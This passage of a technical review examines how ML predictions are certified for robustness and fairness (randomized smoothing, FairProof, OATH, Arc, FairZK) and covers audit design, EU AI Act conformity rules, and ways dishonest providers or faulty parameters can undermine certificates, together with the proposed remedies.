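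| Client-side smoothing with proved answers (not yet built) | Client, with a proof from the provider for each answer | The provider sees the noisy copies. The client sees one class per copy. | Would also catch invented answers and changes of model during the run. |

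## What auditors and regulators can check

Suppose a bank tells its regulator that every loan decision its model issues is certified fair. The claim holds only if the bank ran the certification procedure correctly, the model it certified is the one it used for those decisions, and the parameters were strict enough for the certificates to be meaningful. Any one of these conditions can fail on its own. For example, the bank could correctly certify a model it never deploys, or deploy the certified model with a similarity constraint so narrow that hardly any two applicants count as similar.

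FairProof and PANDA can settle the first two points for each decision that comes with a proof, provided all applicants see the same commitment. They can't settle the third, because a proof only shows that a certificate follows from the stated parameters.

Certificates for individual decisions leave out the people who never received a decision. Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues warn in *Confidential Guardian* that a dishonest institution can use abstention to discriminate or deny services while pretending to be uncertain. If a bank's model certifies 95% of applications from one neighbourhood and 60% from another, every decision it issues is certified, but 40% of applicants from the second neighbourhood have to wait for a member of staff. A regulator therefore also needs the abstention rate for each group.

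### Who sets the similarity constraint

The bank has a reason to choose a narrow similarity constraint, because when a certificate has to cover fewer comparisons, the model passes more often and fewer cases go to staff. An applicant who wants a certified approval has the same incentive. Researchers who want a regulator to set the constraint can therefore make the same argument whether the bank or the applicant runs the procedure.

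Choosing a fairness definition is also a judgement about people, and no measurement of the model can replace it. Jovanović and colleagues point out that fairness has no universal definition. Their system and FairProof weight attributes differently, and neither choice follows from the mathematics. Segal, Adi and colleagues (2021) note in *Fairness in the Eyes of the Data* that fairness can depend on the application and its legal and social context, so they design a test for a definition that others have already accepted. A regulator that publishes one constraint for all lenders would also make their certificates comparable.

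The regulator would have to fix more than the constraint. *Rethinking Certification for Trustworthy Machine Learning-Based Applications* (Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues, 2023) argues that the definition of a property like robustness has to include the method of verifying it. For randomized smoothing, the regulator would at least have to fix the tolerated error probability. It could let the bank choose the number of noisy copies, because using too few only causes more abstentions.

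The regulator would also need to know how the bank scales its data. A constraint of 2 for age covers a gap of almost two years if the model receives ages in years, but it covers any age gap if the bank first rescales ages to lie between 0 and 1. The regulator would have to look beyond the protected attributes too. *FairZK* notes that removing a sensitive attribute from the training data does not eliminate bias, because bias can return through correlated attributes. If postcodes closely follow ethnic background, a constraint that treats people from different postcodes as dissimilar would allow this bias.

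### A regulator's signature on a hidden model

Segal and colleagues proposed a protocol in which a regulator tests a model without seeing its weights, and clients later check that their predictions come from the same model. The protocol uses secure multiparty computation and a digest, a short value computed from all the weights. Nobody can feasibly find two models with the same digest.

1. The regulator creates a secret key for signing and publishes a matching key with which anyone can check its signatures.
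2. The provider and the regulator run a joint computation. The provider contributes the weights, and the regulator contributes test cases with known outcomes. The regulator learns only whether the model passed and what its digest is.
3. If the model passed, the regulator signs the digest together with the fairness definition, the permitted gap and the confidence level.
4. For each query, the provider and the client run another joint computation. The client receives the prediction and the digest of the weights that produced it, and checks that the regulator signed this digest.

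If a provider swaps models, the digest won't have a valid signature, so the client rejects the answer. The provider never sees the client's input. The regulator signs the terms of the test along with the digest, so it could also sign an approved similarity constraint.

The test itself concerns groups. In its basic form, it compares the model's error rates for different groups and requires the largest gap to stay below a limit ε. If the measured gap is g, the regulator needs at least

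2/(ε − g)² × ln(2GK/δ)

test cases from every group, where G is the number of groups, K the number of possible outcomes and δ the tolerated probability of passing a model that exceeds the limit. With two groups, two outcomes, δ = 0.05 and a limit of 5 percentage points, a measured gap of 1 point requires about 6,300 people per group. A measured gap of 3 points requires about 25,400, because halving the distance to the limit quadruples the sample.

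Small groups are therefore hard to protect. Segal and colleagues trained models on six datasets, and only two models passed at a limit of 5 points. One model that recognised gender from photographs had a gap of 1.2 points but failed because the test set had too few faces.

The regulator must also keep its test cases secret, or the provider could train a model to behave well on exactly those people. When only public data are available, Segal and colleagues suggest that the provider first commit to its model and the regulator then alter the test images at random, for instance by rotating or cropping them. In one of their experiments, the accuracy of a model built to recognise the altered images and behave fairly only on them fell from 91.4% to 81.9%. But the method assumes that fair and unfair models respond differently to altered images, which they could support only by experiment. Fixed test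 sets are a common weakness. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) reviewed nine certification schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable to providers that tailor a model to the audit.

The protocol protects against a malicious provider but assumes that the regulator and the client are semi-honest. A regulator that signs without a proper test would defeat the protocol. Segal and colleagues allow for several regulators, so clients can choose one they trust. They estimated from a count of logical operations that computing the digest would add about 25% to the computation for each secure prediction.

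### Receipts for a later audit

*Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) presents Arc, a framework that links the training data, the model and each prediction, so that a client with a complaint about one particular decision can request an audit long afterwards. Auditors can't resolve such a complaint with a signature obtained before deployment.

Several computing parties run the certification together using secure multiparty computation. For a loan model, they might be the bank, the regulator and a consumer organisation.

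1. Before training, everyone who supplies data commits to it. The computing parties train the model, commit to the result and sign the commitments, and the data owners sign them too.
2. For each prediction, the model's owner shows that it has entered the committed model. The client gets the prediction and a receipt with commitments to the data, the model, the input and the answer.
3. To request an audit, the client submits the receipt with the original input and answer. The owners of the model and the data enter their secrets again.
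4. The computing parties check everything against the receipt and then run the audit. If something doesn't match, the protocol identifies who is at fault.

One available audit, a smoothing test adapted from Phoenix, checks whether a prediction is robust, or individually fair, at the chosen confidence level. Other audits estimate which training examples or whose data influenced a prediction, and which attributes mattered most.

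Arc comes closer than the signature protocol to checking the bank's claim because it tests the decision a person received. But a successful audit, like any smoothing certificate, covers only the vote over noisy copies of the input, so the bank would have to base its decisions on that vote from the start.

The audits also happen on request, while the bank's claim covers every decision. If a regulator asked for a random sample of 300 receipts and all of them passed, it could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the bank's decisions would fail. But the clients hold the receipts, and those who respond may not be typical.

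### Checking the committed model quickly

Arc's main technical advance is a check that someone has entered the same model or data as before, which takes little computation. Suppose a model has three weights, 3, 1 and 4. Its owner commits to the polynomial 3b + b² + 4b³, which has those weights as coefficients. At audit time, the parties draw a random value for b, say 2, and compute the polynomial from the shared weights. The result is 42, and the owner has to prove that the committed polynomial gives the same number. If the owner had entered 5 instead of 4 as the last weight, the result would be 50.

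Two different polynomials can agree at only a few points, so comparing them at a random point from a very large range will almost certainly expose any change. The parties only add shared numbers and multiply them by public ones, which they can do without exchanging messages. A random mask hides the result, because the unmasked value would reveal something about the weights.

Lycklama and colleagues compared this with a standard hash function, which Segal and colleagues used for their digest. The table gives the training times with semi-honest parties on a fast local network.

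| Model | Parameters | Training alone | Added by Arc | Added by hashing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 3,000 | 119 s | 5 s | 545 s |
| Digits | 431,000 | 123 min | 1.3 min | 2.9 h |
| Photographs | 3.9 million | 15 h | 4.1 min | 9.8 h |
| Text | 85 million | 5.4 days | 11 min | 1.1 days |

The checks on predictions took at least ten times as long as the predictions themselves, but still only seconds for most models and minutes for the text model. With hashing, a single prediction by the photograph model took more than thirty hours on a slow connection. The estimate of 25% was therefore far too optimistic for current systems. Segal and colleagues had warned that faster methods of secure prediction would increase the digest's relative overhead.

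A receipt takes up 720 bytes whatever the size of the model, so clients can store it easily. The owners of the model and training data have a greater burden, because they must keep the exact model and data for as long as anyone may request an audit. A data owner that has deleted its records can no longer take part.

Arc tolerates malicious parties as long as at least one computing party in each phase is honest, but faster versions need an honest majority. Banks usually train their models alone, on their own machines. Arc allows this, but the bank must then prove that it trained the model and computed each prediction correctly. Lycklama and colleagues did not include these proofs in their measurements.

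### Group fairness in the decisions people received

Other systems prove a property of the decisions as a whole rather than testing single ones. The usual property is demographic parity, which compares approval rates between groups. If a bank approves 60% of one group and 52% of another, the gap is 8 percentage points, and the regulator decides how large a gap to permit.

*OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) has the provider commit to its model and prove in zero knowledge that the fairness gap is small enough on a dataset the provider chooses. The provider could choose a dataset that makes the gap look small, so *OATH* later repeats the test on real queries.

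While the service is running, the provider and the client sign each query and answer, and the client sends the auditor a commitment to both. These steps took about a quarter of a second per query in tests and require no zero-knowledge proof. If the two sides later disagree, their signatures show which is lying.

At the audit, the provider proves that the gap over all recorded decisions is within the limit. The provider could still have falsified the records or used another model, so the auditor randomly samples the same number of decisions from each group. For each sampled decision, the provider proves that the committed model gave the recorded answer and that the record matches the client's commitment.

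A small sample is enough because a provider has to falsify many records to change the gap noticeably. To shift it by an amount ε, the provider must change the approval rate of at least one group by ε/2 or more, so at least that share of the group's records must be false. If the auditor checks ν records from each group, the provider escapes with a probability of at most

(1 − ε/2)^ν.

With 3,800 records per group, a provider that shifts the gap by one percentage point has about a 5 in a billion chance of going undetected. If it shifts the gap by a quarter of a point, the chance is 0.9%.

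The sample size doesn't need to grow with the number of queries. For a simple loan model, the audit took about 83 minutes on a laptop. For a network with 42.5 million parameters, Franzese and colleagues estimated just under ten seconds per query when they spread the audit time over all queries.

OATH assumes that the provider, the auditor and the clients do not collude, that neither the provider nor the auditor invents clients, and that clients enter truthful data. The auditor learns how many people in each group used the service, but no individual inputs.

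The published version, *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025), stresses that certificates based on a fixed dataset no longer guarantee fairness when the population of clients changes. OATH can detect such a change because it audits real queries, but only after people have received the decisions.

### A proof from the weights alone

FairZK uses the model's weights and summary statistics about the population, and needs no test cases or record of queries. The statistics are how much the average of each attribute differs between two groups and how far people's values can lie from their group's average. A bank could take such figures from a census.

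The provider uses these statistics to compute an upper bound on the gap. Each layer of a network can stretch a difference between two lists of numbers by at most a factor called its spectral norm. If the groups' averages differ by 0.2 and the first layer's factor is 3, the difference after its weighted sums is at most 0.6. The spread within the groups limits how much nonlinear functions such as ReLU can add to that difference. The provider then proves in zero knowledge that it calculated the bound correctly from the committed weights.

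FairZK took 343 seconds to produce a fairness proof for a network with 47 million parameters, and one proof covers the whole model. The guarantee applies to any population that fits the statistics used in the proof. But loan applicants are not a random sample of a country, so national statistics may not describe a bank's customers. FairZK can also use statistics from a large private dataset, with an additional proof that they are correct. As with any commitment, each applicant would still need evidence that the committed model made the decision about them.

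### Equal rates and equal treatment

Treating similar people alike and approving groups at equal rates are different kinds of fairness, and neither implies the other. A lender that approves everyone with an income above 30,000 treats similar people alike, except near the cut-off. But if 70% of one group and 40% of another earn more than that, their approval rates differ by 30 percentage points. A lender that approved half of each group by lottery would have equal rates, but could give two identical applicants opposite answers.

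OATH can create a conflict with FairProof because the provider sets a separate pass mark for each group to bring their approval rates together. If the marks are 0.60 and 0.55, two applicants who both score 0.57 get different decisions because of their group. FairProof ignores differences in sensitive attributes, so this would be unfair under its definition if the applicants were otherwise identical. A regulator that requires both kinds of evidence has to decide which takes priority.

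The sampling in OATH also protects the statistic much better than any one person. Suppose 100,000 people in a group apply and the bank secretly uses another model for ten of them. An audit of 3,800 records would have about a 68% chance of missing all ten, and the approval rate would barely change. Each of the ten has a 3.8% chance of being in the sample. An individual certificate with a valid proof would protect each of them, but it would not show the regulator that the bank refuses one group far more often than another.

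### Evidence about data and training

Anisetti and colleagues propose certifying the training data, the training process and the model in operation separately. A property like fairness or robustness depends on all three, so they argue that testing the finished model is not enough.

One example is a program that detects malicious software from performance data, which an attacker may disguise to avoid detection. The training data passed because the check found no examples planted by an attacker. The training process failed because the developers had used neither randomized smoothing nor adversarial training, which is training on deliberately altered examples. The model also failed, because it recognised none of the disguised malicious samples when it was required to recognise more than 95% of them.

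Anyone could have rejected this model from the last test alone. According to Anisetti and colleagues, the other checks are useful because they show that the fault was in the training, not the data. They can also reveal problems that a certificate cannot. If a bank's model learned from biased past decisions, its answers may be stable and still reproduce the bias. Inspecting the data might expose this.

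However, none of this evidence guarantees a single prediction. Training on noisy inputs makes a smoothing certificate more likely to succeed, but someone still has to run the procedure for each input, and training records can't show that anyone did. A model that recognised 96% of the disguised samples would have passed the third test, although it missed the rest and might miss more under an untried attack. An applicant who wants to know whether a small difference would have changed their result learns little from a well-documented training process.

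### Who assesses conformity under the EU AI Act

European law relies mainly on this broader kind of evidence. Under the EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689), a high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment before it goes on the market or into use. Article 43 specifies who carries out the assessment.

The Act classes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect financial fraud. Providers assess these systems themselves, without an outside body, under a procedure called internal control. The provider checks its own quality management system, examines its technical documentation against the Act's requirements, and confirms that the development process matches that documentation. The Act defines the provider as the company that develops a system or markets it under its own name, so a bank that buys a scoring model from another firm does not normally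 carry out this assessment.

The rules for biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, are stricter. Providers may assess their own systems only if they have fully applied recognised European standards or common specifications. Otherwise they must use a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to assess such systems.

Medical device law covers diagnostic software and usually requires a notified body to assess software that informs a diagnosis. The notified body then also checks the software against the requirements of the AI Act. An outside assessor therefore normally reviews the scan service before launch, but not the loan service.

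Even when a bank assesses itself, the market surveillance authority, normally its financial supervisor, can demand the documentation and training data, and under certain conditions the source code. It therefore has less need than an applicant for proofs that hide the weights. But to establish which model answered a particular applicant, it would need more than documentation, such as a receipt or a proof tied to a commitment.

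The Act does not require formal certificates for predictions. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including, where appropriate, measures against inputs designed to cause mistakes. Article 10 requires providers to examine their data for possible biases. Neither article specifies a certified radius or a similarity constraint. The certificates that notified bodies issue under the Act cover the system as a whole and are valid for up to four or five years, depending on the type of system. A bank may include smoothing certificates in its evidence, but it can also rely on ordinary tests.

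The original timetable applied these rules to credit scoring from August 2026 and to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028, respectively, at the latest.

A system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, which is either a change to its intended purpose or a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance with the Act's requirements. If a system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider defined and documented in advance do not count. A bank could therefore describe regular updates of such a model in its original documentation and avoid a new legal assessment for each one, even though every update changes the weights and requires a new commitment.

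## How parameter choices and faithful execution affect a certificate

The EU AI Act prescribes neither a certified radius nor a similarity constraint, so whoever runs the certification procedure also chooses these parameters, which determine how much a certificate guarantees. Jovanović and colleagues want the provider to run it because a careless or dishonest client could choose the parameters badly or skip steps. Their argument's strength depends on how much a bad choice or a faulty run can distort a certificate, and on whether anyone else would notice.

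### Noise level and threshold

In randomized smoothing, the noise level σ and the threshold τ for the winning share of votes together fix the certified radius:

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(τ).

If τ is 0.5, then Φ⁻¹(τ) is zero, so the radius is zero at any noise level. A certificate with this threshold shows only that the classifier predicts the class for most noisy copies of this one input. It does not cover any change to the input, even though the run looks like any other and ends in "certified".

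The table gives the radius and the pass mark for σ = 0.5, 128 copies and α = 0.001.

| Threshold τ | Certified radius | Pass mark out of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 82 |
| 0.60 | 0.13 | 95 |
| 0.75 | 0.34 | 111 |
| 0.90 | 0.64 | 125 |

A scan with 90 votes gets a certificate only in the first row, so a client who learns the result but not the threshold learns very little.

At a fixed threshold, doubling σ doubles the radius, but the model still has to classify the noisier copies correctly. In *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, Voráček and Hein (2022) report results for 500 CIFAR-10 photographs. With σ = 0.12, they certified 78% of the photographs with the correct class at radius 0.25 and none at radius 0.5. With σ = 1, they certified 45% at radius 0.25 and 11% at radius 2.

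Jovanović and colleagues kept the radius at 0.34 and varied the noise. They retrained the digit model for each noise level and lowered the threshold to match.

| Noise level σ | Accuracy | Digits certified at radius 0.34 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 96.8% | 86.1% |
| 0.75 | 95.5% | 78.8% |
| 1.0 | 94.3% | 68.1% |
| 1.5 | 91.3% | 44.0% |

The last column is labelled certified accuracy, but it counts every digit on which the model did not abstain, including those it misclassified. At σ = 1.5, a class needs a true share of only 59% instead of 75%, yet the model reaches the pass mark about half as often. Ordinary accuracy drops by less than six points, so it is a poor indicator of this decline. But the mistake causes harm only through abstentions, which both the provider and the client can see.

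Misreporting σ is more dangerous. A provider that adds noise at σ = 0.25 but claims 0.5 doubles every reported radius, and the weaker noise also makes the votes more unanimous.

A subtler error is to choose the noise level σ separately for each input. Cohen and colleagues keep σ fixed because each value defines a different smoothed classifier. Suppose a hospital runs a scan at three noise levels and reports the largest certified radius. It might choose another noise level for a slightly altered scan, and nothing guarantees that the two classifiers agree. The error is tempting because small and large radii call for different noise levels.

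### Number of copies and error level

Using too few copies leaves some inputs uncertified that more copies would certify, but it does not create false certificates. Raising the number of copies from 128 to 1,000 lowers the pass mark from 87.5% to about 80% of the votes. An input with a true share of 87.5% then passes practically every time instead of about half the time.

By contrast, raising the error level α from 0.001 to 0.05 lowers Phoenix's pass mark only from 112 to 106, so the vote counts behind the certificates would look much the same. But the procedure may then issue fifty times as many false certificates for borderline inputs. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, gives an α of 0.001 and 100,000 copies as the usual choices in research, and describes α as a failure budget that a single test uses up.

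### Rerunning until the test passes

Anyone who repeats the procedure until it passes overspends this budget. Take an input whose true share lies a hair below the threshold, so that every pass overstates it. One run passes with a probability of at most 0.001. With fresh noise each time, the chance of at least one pass in k runs is at most

1 − (1 − 0.001)^k.

For 100 runs this is 9.5%, and for 693 runs it is 50%. (With 128 copies the true figures are slightly lower, because votes come in whole numbers and so a single run passes with a probability of 0.00088.) The input may still be stable within the radius, since real networks often do better than the worst case, but the certificate is no longer good evidence of this.

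At 160 queries per run, 693 runs take about 111,000 queries, slightly more than one standard research run with 100,000 copies. A client could afford that many queries to an ordinary online service if the service is cheap. In Phoenix, 693 runs of the digit model would occupy the provider's machine for a week.

In Phoenix, only the client can cheat in this way, because the provider cannot read the encrypted vote counts and so doesn't know which runs to repeat.

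Rerunning the test can enlarge a certificate but can't easily produce one that the true share doesn't support. If the true share is 70%, which supports a radius of 0.26 instead of 0.34, a single run of the digit test has about a 2.6 in a million chance of passing. A cheat would need roughly 260,000 runs for an even chance.

*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes the same arithmetic for wrong predictions and calls it the Nag Factor, after children who keep asking until their parents give in. If a randomized classifier answers correctly with probability p, it gets all of N attempts right with probability p^N. At p = 0.99, that is 37% for 100 attempts. On CIFAR-10, a smoothed classifier that voted over 100 noisy copies of each input became less reliable the more often the attacker tried, whereas a version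 that used the same noise every time did not.

Fixing the noise removes the benefit of asking again, but it creates another weakness. The error level α holds only if nobody chose the input with knowledge of the noise. Someone who knows the fixed noise could search for an input that happens to pass with it. Lucas and colleagues found that a standard attack worked about as well against fixed noise as against fresh noise once the vote used around five copies. This result is reassuring about that attack but is not a guarantee, so a provider that fixes the noise should keep it secret.

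An honest party may also need to continue after a failed test. Voráček notes that 100,000 copies may turn out to be too few, and by then the test has used up the allowed error probability α. His solution is a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that are all correct at once with probability 1 − α. In one version, the procedure tests only when the number of copies reaches a power of two, and the k-th test is allowed an error probability of α/(k(k + 1)). The first test, at 2 copies, gets half of α, the second a sixth and the third a twelfth. These fractions add up to one, so the procedure can go on for as long as necessary. It can also stop after a few copies if the input clearly can't be certified.

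For a fixed number of runs, dividing α by that number is enough (a Bonferroni correction). Ten runs at 0.0001 each keep the total α at 0.001 and raise Phoenix's pass mark from 112 to 115. *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses both remedies to estimate the radius conservatively.

### The similarity constraint

In their fairness test, Jovanović and colleagues set the similarity constraint θ to 2 for age and 1 for education level. Suppose someone shrinks both tenfold, to 0.2 and 0.1, and the data record age in whole years and education in whole levels. An applicant one year older is then at distance 5, and an applicant one education level higher is at distance 10. Both exceed the limit of 1, so the certificate covers only applicants with exactly the same age and education. With continuous attributes, a few neighbours would remain, but shrinking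 θ tenfold for each of six attributes would make the covered region a million times smaller.

The certificate also becomes much easier to get. The noise in each attribute is proportional to θ, so it falls to a tenth as well, and the noisy copies barely differ from the original. If a bank reports certificates for nearly all applicants, its model may be fair, or θ may be so small that the constraint requires almost nothing. A reader cannot tell which from the rate alone.

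An auditor has to look at the constraint, the noise and the threshold together. Jovanović and colleagues point out that one can increase the noise and lower the threshold without changing the guarantee. Noise that exactly matched θ would have required a threshold of about 0.85. They used more noise and a threshold of 0.719, which looks lax on its own, but the guarantee still covers the same people.

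### Wrong settings with right-looking results

Other parameters in Phoenix control how closely it approximates the sign function on encrypted scores. It applies several polynomials in a row, and the reliability theorem holds only if it applies each of them enough times. Jovanović and colleagues tested fewer applications than the theorem requires, using their simulation without encryption on the digit model.

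The theorem does not apply to any of the 15 reduced settings. Seven of them still gave the same final outcome as ordinary smoothing for more than 99% of the digits, but others failed almost completely.

| Applications of the four polynomials | Vote counts that matched | Final outcomes that matched |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 1, 2, 2 (theorem holds) | 100% | 100% |
| 4, 1, 2, 2 | 99.20% | 99.97% |
| 3, 1, 2, 2 | 89.63% | 99.77% |
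| 2, 1, 2, 2 | 60.93% | 97.15% |
| 1, 1, 2, 2 | 3.00% | 25.48% |
| 6, 1, 1, 2 | 5.97% | 1.89% |

Phoenix got the votes wrong for one digit in ten when it applied the first polynomial three times instead of six. The result still almost always matched that of a correct run, because a few misplaced votes rarely change the test's outcome. This setting would save a provider 12 of the 53 sequential multiplications and a good deal of computing time. A client who could compare the results for 100 random digits with those of a correct run would have about a 79% chance of finding no mismatch.

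Jovanović and colleagues suggest that reduced settings may be useful where formal guarantees are not essential, but the purpose of a certificate is to provide a formal guarantee. The matches come from ordinary test images, whereas an attacker would look for images whose scores are so close together that the approximation fails. Output that looks right is therefore not evidence that the guarantee holds.

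### Weak or altered random numbers

The noise used in a run can also be faulty. Computers usually generate it with a formula that turns a starting value into random-looking numbers, then shape those numbers into a Gaussian distribution. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, studied how weak or altered random numbers affect certificates. They certified 500 CIFAR-10 photographs, using 10,000 noisy copies of each, and compared the radii with those from sound random numbers.

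Among photographs that kept the same predicted class, the most effective alteration inflated the radius by more than half for 28% and more than doubled it for 18%. In the most extreme case, the radius came out 81 times too large. No radius can exceed about 0.8 at the noise level and number of copies used, so that photograph's true radius was at most 0.01, and the alteration made a very fragile prediction look solid. Milder alterations, which were harder to spot, still more than doubled the radius for 4% to 5% of the photographs.

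The model's accuracy hardly changed, so a user who watched only the accuracy would have suspected nothing. NIST's standard tests for random numbers missed the subtler alterations at their default settings but caught them with longer samples. Tests for whether numbers follow a Gaussian distribution caught other cases, though no single test caught all of them reliably.

Dahiya and colleagues concede that their attacker needs access to the random number generator, which is a strong assumption. They cite a precedent in which the US National Security Agency put a backdoor into a generator that a widely used encryption library adopted as its default. The attacker could also be a third party, such as a cloud company or software supplier, that alters the random numbers without the knowledge of an honest provider or client.

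They propose randomness standards written for machine learning. Cryptography needs unpredictable numbers, while smoothing needs numbers with exactly the right distribution, so official tests should check the Gaussian noise as well as the raw numbers. They suggest running several tests on samples of around 100,000. They expect separate tests for approving a system and for monitoring it in use, because NIST's tests take hours to run. They also want evaluators to treat the software that shapes the noise as security-critical.

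More efficient statistics can make a certificate more dependent on random numbers being drawn honestly. Voráček's improved bound uses one additional random number w between 0 and 1. If all 100 copies get the same label and σ is 0.5, the ordinary bound gives a radius of 0.75. His bound on the winning share is (α/w)^(1/100), which gives a radius of 1.00 if w is 0.01. The guarantee is valid when w is drawn at random, but anyone who could choose w could use it to set the radius.

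### Rounding errors in smoothing

Smoothing on a real computer can produce a false certificate even with perfect random numbers. Voráček and Hein constructed a simple classifier for which the standard procedure certifies a radius of 1.26, although the answer changes at a distance of about 0.8.

The cause is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and the input is 0.823. To get a noisy copy near 0.01, it must add noise of about −0.81, which it can store only in steps of 0.001. The copy may be 0.011 or 0.012, but never 0.0113, which an input of 0 can produce. A classifier can therefore use the last digits of a noisy copy to rule out 0.823 as the original input.

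This undermines the central idea of smoothing, that the noisy copies of neighbouring inputs overlap heavily. A CIFAR-10 photograph contains 3,072 numbers, so it offers thousands of such clues. Voráček and Hein calculate that a photograph that is not too dark shares almost no noisy copies with some neighbour, even though the two differ by at most 2 of 255 brightness levels in any value. The chance that a given copy could have come from both is about 2 in 10 million.

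Voráček and Hein prove that someone could build a classifier that gets a certificate with radius 3 for each of 1,000 test photographs, although an alteration of size 1 or less changes each answer. A company that knows a certification agency's test images could use such a classifier on them to impress the agency, and run a normal model on everything else. Voráček and Hein compare this to the diesel scandal, in which car makers' software recognised the emissions test.

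Their repair works for inputs made of whole numbers, such as pixel values from 0 to 255:

1. Calculate, with as much precision as necessary, how likely each whole number would be if one added Gaussian noise to the pixel and rounded the result.
2. Draw a random 64-bit integer and use it to pick one of these whole numbers.
3. Give the model the resulting image.

The repaired procedure never adds an imprecise noise value to the input, so the input leaves no trace in the last digits of the copies. In the example with the false radius of 1.26, the repaired procedure certifies a radius of only 0.6.

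For the ordinary networks tested, certified accuracy differed by at most 0.4 percentage points between the standard and the repaired procedure. The flaw therefore matters mainly when a provider might have built the model to exploit it. The repaired procedure took 8.67 seconds to certify an ImageNet photograph, compared with 8.65 for the standard one, but only because it reused the same noise for every photograph. With fresh noise each time, it took 129 seconds. Reusing noise is legitimate for a test set fixed in advance, but a service whose clients might learn the noise would need the slower version or a faster implementation.

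The repair also assumes access to a fair coin, so it does not help against the altered generators that Dahiya and colleagues studied.

### The same weights on different machines

Linear bound propagation needs no noise, but rounding can make its results wrong too. On a computer that keeps three significant digits, 1000 + 1 − 1000 is 0, because 1001 rounds to 1000. If the computer subtracts first, the result is 1. A neural network adds up hundreds of numbers for each neuron, and the order of addition depends on the processor, the software and how many inputs are processed at once.

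Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built digit-recognition networks that behave differently depending on how they are run. A network classified 98.11% of the images correctly on some machines but only 0.11% on others, with identical weights. One network failed on a graphics processor when it received images one at a time but worked normally when it received ten together.

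They then ran eight verifiers on these networks, including β-CROWN, a descendant of CROWN. All eight caught the easiest network, but none caught the hardest one or the one that responded to numerical precision. The hardest network never misbehaved in the eight environments they tried, but the precision network behaved exactly as designed.

The verifiers correctly bound what the network would compute in exact arithmetic, but the deployed network's results differ slightly. A designer can make that difference large. Szász and colleagues stress that more precise verification would not help unless the deployed network used the same precision. For an honest provider, the difference matters mainly when a margin is close to zero.

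A commitment to the weights gives no protection here, because the weights are the same on every machine. A bank could give its regulator the genuine model, which passes certification on the regulator's computer but behaves differently on the bank's. Certifying a model for a particular environment would fix this. If the deployed network always adds numbers in the same order and at the same precision, bound propagation that follows the same order is sound. Szász and colleagues have not built a verifier that does this.

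Smoothing has an advantage here because it runs the deployed model itself. If the certificate and the prediction come from the same machine, any odd behaviour of that machine also shows up in the votes.

### Which faults the other side could notice

Everyone can see weak parameters if the party that chose them publishes them truthfully. Hidden faults are harder to find:

| Fault | Could the other party notice? | What an auditor would need |
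|---|---|---|
| Weaker noise than reported | A client could not. A provider that receives unencrypted copies can measure their spread. | The input and the seed, to recompute the noise |
| Reruns until a pass | A client could not. A provider may see unusually many queries about one input. | A register of every run |
| Altered random numbers | A client could not. A provider could test the noise in the copies it receives. | Long tests of the Gaussian noise, or the seed |
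| Approximation set too coarsely in Phoenix | A client almost certainly could not. | The provider's settings and code |
| A model that exploits rounding in the noise | A client that uses the repaired procedure is safe. | A repeat run with the repaired procedure |
| A model that changes with the machine | A client may catch an answer that contradicts its certificate. | Tests on the provider's own machines |

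A client can ruin a certificate, as Jovanović and colleagues argue, but when the client smooths through ordinary queries, the provider receives all the noisy copies and can check much of the work. A client who receives a finished certificate from the provider can check almost none of it. Unfaithful execution is therefore easier to detect when the client runs certification, at least when the input is not encrypted, and on that basis alone the client is the better choice. A third party that has to rely on the certificate needs more than either side's assurance that it was computed correctly.

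### Published parameters, a shared seed and one registered run

The remedies fit together into one procedure:

1. The provider publishes the similarity constraint or radius, σ, τ, the number of copies, α and the scale of the data. It also commits to its model.
2. The client commits to its input and registers the run.
3. The two sides generate a seed together by exchanging commitments.
4. The seed determines all the noise, so an auditor with access to the input can recompute every noisy copy and repeat the run.
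5. An abandoned run counts as an abstention.

The client should commit to an input, and the provider to the model, before either sees the seed. Otherwise, the client could search for an input that passes with that particular noise, or the provider could adjust the model to suit it.

Allowing only one run may seem harsh on an honest client with a borderline input. Using more copies from the start, or a confidence sequence, is better than allowing repeat runs because both reduce abstentions without exceeding the error budget. A client could also get around the register by changing one pixel and registering the scan as a new input, so the provider would have to limit each client's runs or divide α among them.

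No published system seems to combine all these steps, but someone who certifies a private second opinion hardly needs them. They need only choose the parameters before seeing any votes, use the repaired procedure and run it once.

### What users read into a valid certificate

A certificate can mislead the person who receives it even when the certification was run faithfully with sensible parameters. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certificates may currently offer more "security theater" than security, because words like "certified" and "guarantee" suggest more than the mathematics proves.

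Their main example is the mistaken belief that a certificate shows that nobody has tampered with the input. A certificate gives only a distance within which the class cannot change, so an input that an attacker has already altered can get one too. If someone changes a scan so that the model predicts a tumour, and the altered scan lies well inside the "tumour" region, the procedure certifies the false diagnosis. In the extreme case, a classifier that gives every input the same class with 75% of the votes gets a certificate for every input.

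Users may also think the certificate covers more changes than it does. Rotating an image slightly can change it a lot in Euclidean distance, so the certified radius may not include the rotated image. Cullen and colleagues also show that if an attacker changes every pixel, the certificate covers only a small change to each. An image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels. If all of them change equally, a radius of 0.34 allows a change of only 0.34/√784 per pixel, or about 0.012, which is about 3 of 255 brightness levels.

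They fear that organisations will neglect other safeguards once they have certificates. The argument is based on reasoning about how people interpret such terms, not on a survey of users, so it does not show how common these mistakes are. The mathematical points behind it are sound.

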